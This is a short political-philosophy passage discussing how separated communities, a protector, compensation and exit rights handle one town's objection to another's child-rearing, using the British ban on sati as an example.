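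### Objecting to what happens behind the wall

Suppose no smoke drifts between the towns and each town hears only what it wants to hear. Ruth still believes that the market town corrupts its children. The protector could hide the town from her, but what she objects to would still happen to the children. Bader would set her wish aside, but that doesn't settle whether she is right.

Compensation doesn't help either. When smoke ruins fruit, the money goes to the people who lost the fruit. But if Mei's town paid Ruth 60 for her distress, the children would be no better off. If the town is harming them, the payment goes to the wrong person, and if it isn't, Ruth is paid to tolerate something harmless. The protector can't tell which is true without judging how the market town raises its children.

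Ramsahoye would leave communities alone as long as people can freely enter and leave them. If a regime uses its independence to trap its members, the article allows nonviolent, targeted interventions to dismantle the regime. It does not allow them against a community whose members are content to stay. The article also suggests that other cultures may have to exclude or even eliminate expansionist cultures that can't be contained.

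One of Ramsahoye's examples is sati, the Indian practice of burning widows on their husbands' funeral pyres, which the British East India Company banned. Stronger barriers between communities would have kept out the company, which ruled India largely by conquest, but they would also have prevented the ban. A right to leave might not have saved many widows, since their own relatives were often pressing them to die.

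Communities could agree in advance on a short list of things that nobody may do anywhere, and have the protector enforce it. Ruth, Carlo and Mei would all sign a ban on burning widows. But Ruth and Mei would each also want to ban the way the other's town brings up its children, and neither would agree to the other's ban.
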